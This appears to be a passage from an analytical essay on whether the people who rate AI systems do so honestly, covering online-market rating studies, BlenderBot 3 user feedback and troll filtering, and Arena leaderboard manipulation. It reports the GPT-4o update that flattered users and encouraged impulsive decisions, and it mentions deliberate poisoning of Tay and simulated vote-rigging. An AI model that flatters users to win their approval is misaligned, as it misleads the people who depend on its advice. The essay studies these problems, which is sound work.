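Most people know what a fair division of $10 is, so the participants were mostly training the AI to behave in the same way. Annotators comparing answers about tenancy, politics or medicine may disagree about which answer is better, and so train an AI in conflicting ways. Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about what is fair even in serious matters, such as who should get a kidney. Some people also train an AI maliciously. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to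 post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

The small sums make it difficult to say how much people would sacrifice to teach an AI. Treiman and colleagues cite research showing that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so they might be less willing to teach an AI if it meant giving up larger rewards. Their willingness has also been tested only where teaching is very easy so far. A responder can reject an offer by pressing a key, but an annotator has to read two long answers before she can teach the model anything useful about them. If her reading time is worth a dollar, she gives up about twenty times as much on each pair as a responder could in the whole experiment.

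On the other hand, strategic feedback takes an annotator almost no extra effort once she has read the answers, so the experiments are better evidence about steering than about shirking. They show that many people will give up a few cents to influence an AI, even if they have nothing to gain, and clicking A instead of B is a smaller sacrifice. But the responders didn't have to say anything they believed to be false, and nobody had told them which offers to reject. An annotator who has agreed to follow a company's guidelines may feel less free to steer the AI according to her own views.

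The participants were also new to the task, and the 2023 experiments took about six minutes. An annotator who has compared answers for months may have lost interest in what the model learns, or may have become more confident about what it should learn.

A closer test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could ask two groups to choose the better of two answers to legal questions, where the friendlier answer contains an error that careful readers can spot. They would tell one group that its choices will train a public chatbot, and the other that its choices are for a survey and will train nothing. Afterwards they could pay both groups to identify the legally correct answer. If the first group chose the friendlier answer more often but spotted the error just as well, that would be good evidence that people training a chatbot knowingly choose wrong answers.

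## Users and public voters who rate AI systems

The tenant who asks a chatbot about his deposit may be able to rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. He isn't paid to rate it and can't be fired for choosing the wrong button. He has no need to shirk, because he can skip the rating, as most users do. Much of what tempts or restrains a paid annotator therefore doesn't apply to him. The closest evidence on people like him comes from online markets, which have long relied on ratings from unpaid strangers.

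### Fear and kindness in online markets

On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second, compared with 0.35 when the buyer did. When both sides complained, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers were evidently punishing criticism, since a bad deal may annoy both sides regardless of who rates first. This gave unhappy buyers a reason to praise a bad seller or keep quiet.

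In spring 2007 eBay added ratings that only buyers could give. Sellers saw just the averages, so they couldn't tell who had given them low ratings. About 15% of buyers who gave a seller 1 out of 5 on the new ratings still rated the same deal as positive under the old system, as did about 30% of those who gave 2 out of 5. The old ratings hardly changed, as we would expect if buyers still feared retaliation there.

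But scores of 1 or 2 made up slightly less than 2% of the new ratings, so false praise of this kind can't have exceeded about 0.6% of the total. More dissatisfaction probably went unrecorded because unhappy buyers left no rating. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions, whereas only 1.4% of buyers' ratings in one American sample were not positive.

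Removing the fear of retaliation may also reduce the number of ratings. Buyers on Amazon's German site, where sellers couldn't publicly rate them back, rated about 40% of their purchases, compared with about 70% on eBay. The two sites differ in other ways, but many eBay traders seem to have rated others partly to get a rating in return.

Kindness can also distort ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a website where employers hire freelancers and rate them out of five. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Judging by the tone of employers' written comments, more than half of the increase over six years came from lower standards, not better work.

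In 2013 the website also began asking employers privately whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to anyone outside the company. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave the freelancer four or more stars. Employers almost never rated a freelancer well in private and badly in public. In surveys, some said they feared retaliation, and others said they didn't want to harm the freelancer.

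A later change helps to separate fear from kindness as motives. In March 2015 the website started publishing averages of the private scores, updating them only after five new scores had come in, so that a freelancer couldn't easily work out who had given which score. The scores began to rise almost immediately, although the written comments became no warmer. Anonymity should have removed most of the fear, so many employers were probably giving higher scores out of kindness, though some may still have worried that the freelancer would guess who had scored them.

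Filippas and colleagues describe the choice with a simple rule. An employer who got bad work will give a good rating anyway if

*b* ≤ *c* × (what a bad rating would cost the freelancer).

*b* is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, which works much like a lying cost. *c* is the share of the freelancer's loss that the employer bears, through guilt, an angry message or a refusal to work with her again. If a bad rating would cost the freelancer $500 and *c* is 2%, honesty costs the employer $10, and she will tell the truth only if *b* is more than $10. When most freelancers have five stars, four stars may look like a warning, so an employer who would once have given four feels she has to give five.

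### When the thing rated is a machine

A chatbot can't retaliate with a bad rating when a user gives it a thumbs-down, and no freelancer loses work. The *c* in the formula is then close to zero, so even a slight preference for honesty should be enough to produce an honest rating. Filippas and colleagues predict no inflation when people rate products, and note that scores for products such as films are lower and more varied.

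Kindness may not disappear entirely, though. Proserpio and Zervas found that fewer people left bad hotel reviews once hotels began replying to reviews, although the hotels hadn't improved. Reviewers may have found the replies embarrassing, or realised that a criticism could hurt someone. A chatbot that apologises warmly might have a similar effect on some users.

Users may stay silent much more often than they give dishonest ratings. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022 and let users mark each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that only 31% of users ever rated a message, and they rated only about one message in 25.

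Roughly half of these ratings were thumbs-down. But crowdworkers whom Meta paid to judge a sample of the chatbot's messages considered only 17% of them bad. If users had the same standards as the crowdworkers, they were about five times as likely to react to a bad message as to a good one. Missing ratings therefore made the chatbot look worse than it was, whereas on eBay they made sellers look better. A developer can't correct for missing ratings without knowing who doesn't rate, and why. The bias matters less for comparing two versions of a chatbot, provided the same kinds of people rate both.

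### Hostile users who give honest feedback

Some users try to provoke chatbots. About 30% of BlenderBot 3's users had what Xu and colleagues call adversarial conversations, in which software flagged more than 5% of the messages as unsafe. That cut-off is fairly arbitrary, and because it is based on how people talked, it doesn't show whether they rated honestly. To check the ratings, the researchers asked crowdworkers to judge the same messages.

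| Messages | Judged good in ordinary conversations | Judged good in adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Written by users | 75% | 47% |
| Written by the chatbot, not rated by the user | 85% | 77% |
| Liked by the user | 92% | 81% |
| Marked "off topic" by the user | 39% | 36% |
| Marked "nonsensical" by the user | 54% | 48% |
| Marked "inappropriate" by the user | 44% | 50% |

The hostile users wrote much worse messages than other users, but their ratings were only slightly less reliable. Crowdworkers agreed a little more often with hostile users' complaints about off-topic and nonsensical replies than with other users' complaints. Hostile users' likes were less informative, partly because the chatbot gave worse replies in their conversations. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from hostile users was genuine.

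Disagreement with the crowdworkers is also a poor measure of lying. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported an earlier check in which crowdworkers agreed with only 70% of users' likes, but it counted a message as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. If each crowdworker independently disliked 11% of good messages, at least one would dislike about 30% of them. This could produce the 70% figure even if every user were honest.

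Meta's researchers still wanted to filter out people who gave false feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels in the rest. If a user's labels often differed from the predictions, the filter discarded all of that user's data. Otherwise, it discarded only the labels that looked wrong.

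The researchers tested the filter on a simulated crowd, half of them "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Without the filter, the trained model made errors on 31% of a clean test set. With it, the error rate fell to 12%, compared with 8% if the researchers had known exactly which data came from trolls. But only about half of the data the filter discarded came from trolls. The filter also raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when trolls supplied only unsafe messages and labelled them all safe.

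The filter helped much less with real users. Xu and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on crowdworkers' judgements reached 88.8% with about a quarter as many ratings. The comparison favours the crowdworkers because the test counted their judgements as correct. Still, the small gain from filtering suggests that lying was not the main problem with the users' feedback. The filter may also have removed honest people with unusual opinions, since a user who often disagrees with everyone else is hard to tell from a troll.

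BlenderBot 3 was a weak chatbot by today's standards, and people may treat a more useful one better. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) reports on chatbots that talked to people who had posted toxic comments online, and 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility. The share of hostile conversations fell from 29% in the first wave to 11% in the second, after the researchers had changed their approach, so the chatbot's manner may matter as well as the user's character. The study did not measure whether these people would have rated the chatbot honestly.

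### Thumbs-up for flattery

A model trained on honest ratings can still behave badly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

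Suppose an answer telling the tenant that his case is weak scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while an answer telling him he is bound to win scores 6 and 9. If the developer counts approval for a tenth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If the developer raises that weight to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the tenant's opinion of the two answers has not changed.

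This can happen without anyone misreporting or even telling a white lie. The tenant liked being told he would win, and he gave a thumbs-up to say so. He may regret that rating when he loses in court, but by then the developer has already used it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It could ask the tenant a few months later whether the advice had helped, but many users would probably not reply, which would bias the results again.

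The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to produce the flattery. But its tests before the launch had a weakness similar to that of the thumbs data. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

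People may sincerely prefer an answer even when they know it is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events. The instructions said that one answer admitted to not knowing and the other gave false information. The workers preferred the false answer in 70% of their choices. Another 80 workers, who had to answer a question about the truth of the text afterwards, preferred it in 68% of theirs.

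Nothing important depended on these answers, so the workers may have been judging style. A tenant with a deposit at stake would have more reason to want the truth, but he wouldn't have a label marking the false answer. Even if users are honest, developers shouldn't rely on a like button to find out whether an answer is accurate.

### Votes that rank models

Some people who rate AI systems have a reason to lie. Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better one. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, and tens of millions of people visit the site each month. A high rank brings publicity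 and customers to a model's developer, so the developer and its investors could gain from insincere votes.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used more than 100,000 real votes, covering 55 models, to simulate how much manipulation could distort rankings. Each kind of manipulation they tested could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise a model by up to 45. Nearly every model could gain at least a little.

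These are estimates of what could happen, not evidence that anyone has done it. The simulated votes didn't have to get past the website's defences, which according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) include limits on voting and software to detect bots and malicious users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that a few thousand insincere votes could move a model up or down, but it includes a note in which the website reports no known attempts to manipulate the ranking. That was in January 2025, when less money was at stake. A successful attempt might also go unnoticed.

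The experiments on lying offer little reassurance here. Suppose a better rank is worth $1 million to a company and would take 5,000 insincere votes. Each vote is then worth $200. If casting each one feels as bad as losing ten cents, the discomfort adds up to the equivalent of only $500. An ordinary fan of the company has far less to gain from a single vote, and he can't easily favour its model when the names are hidden. But even if most voters are honest, one determined group may be enough to distort a ranking.

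Fear of exposure is a stronger restraint, because a company caught rigging votes could lose much more than it gained. But a single insincere vote is easy to pass off as a matter of taste, like the annotator's click on A. The website therefore has to look for suspicious patterns across many votes. If it removes everyone who votes unusually, it will also remove some honest voters, as Meta's filter probably did.

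Honest votes can also produce an unreliable ranking when models are close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in 100,000, can change which models come top. The researchers looked for the votes that mattered most, so losing three at random would rarely have this effect. But if so few votes separate two models, there is probably little difference between them, and the website could report them as tied. A company would then have less to gain from a handful of insincere votes, though a tie wouldn't protect the ranking from someone able to move a model by 15 places.
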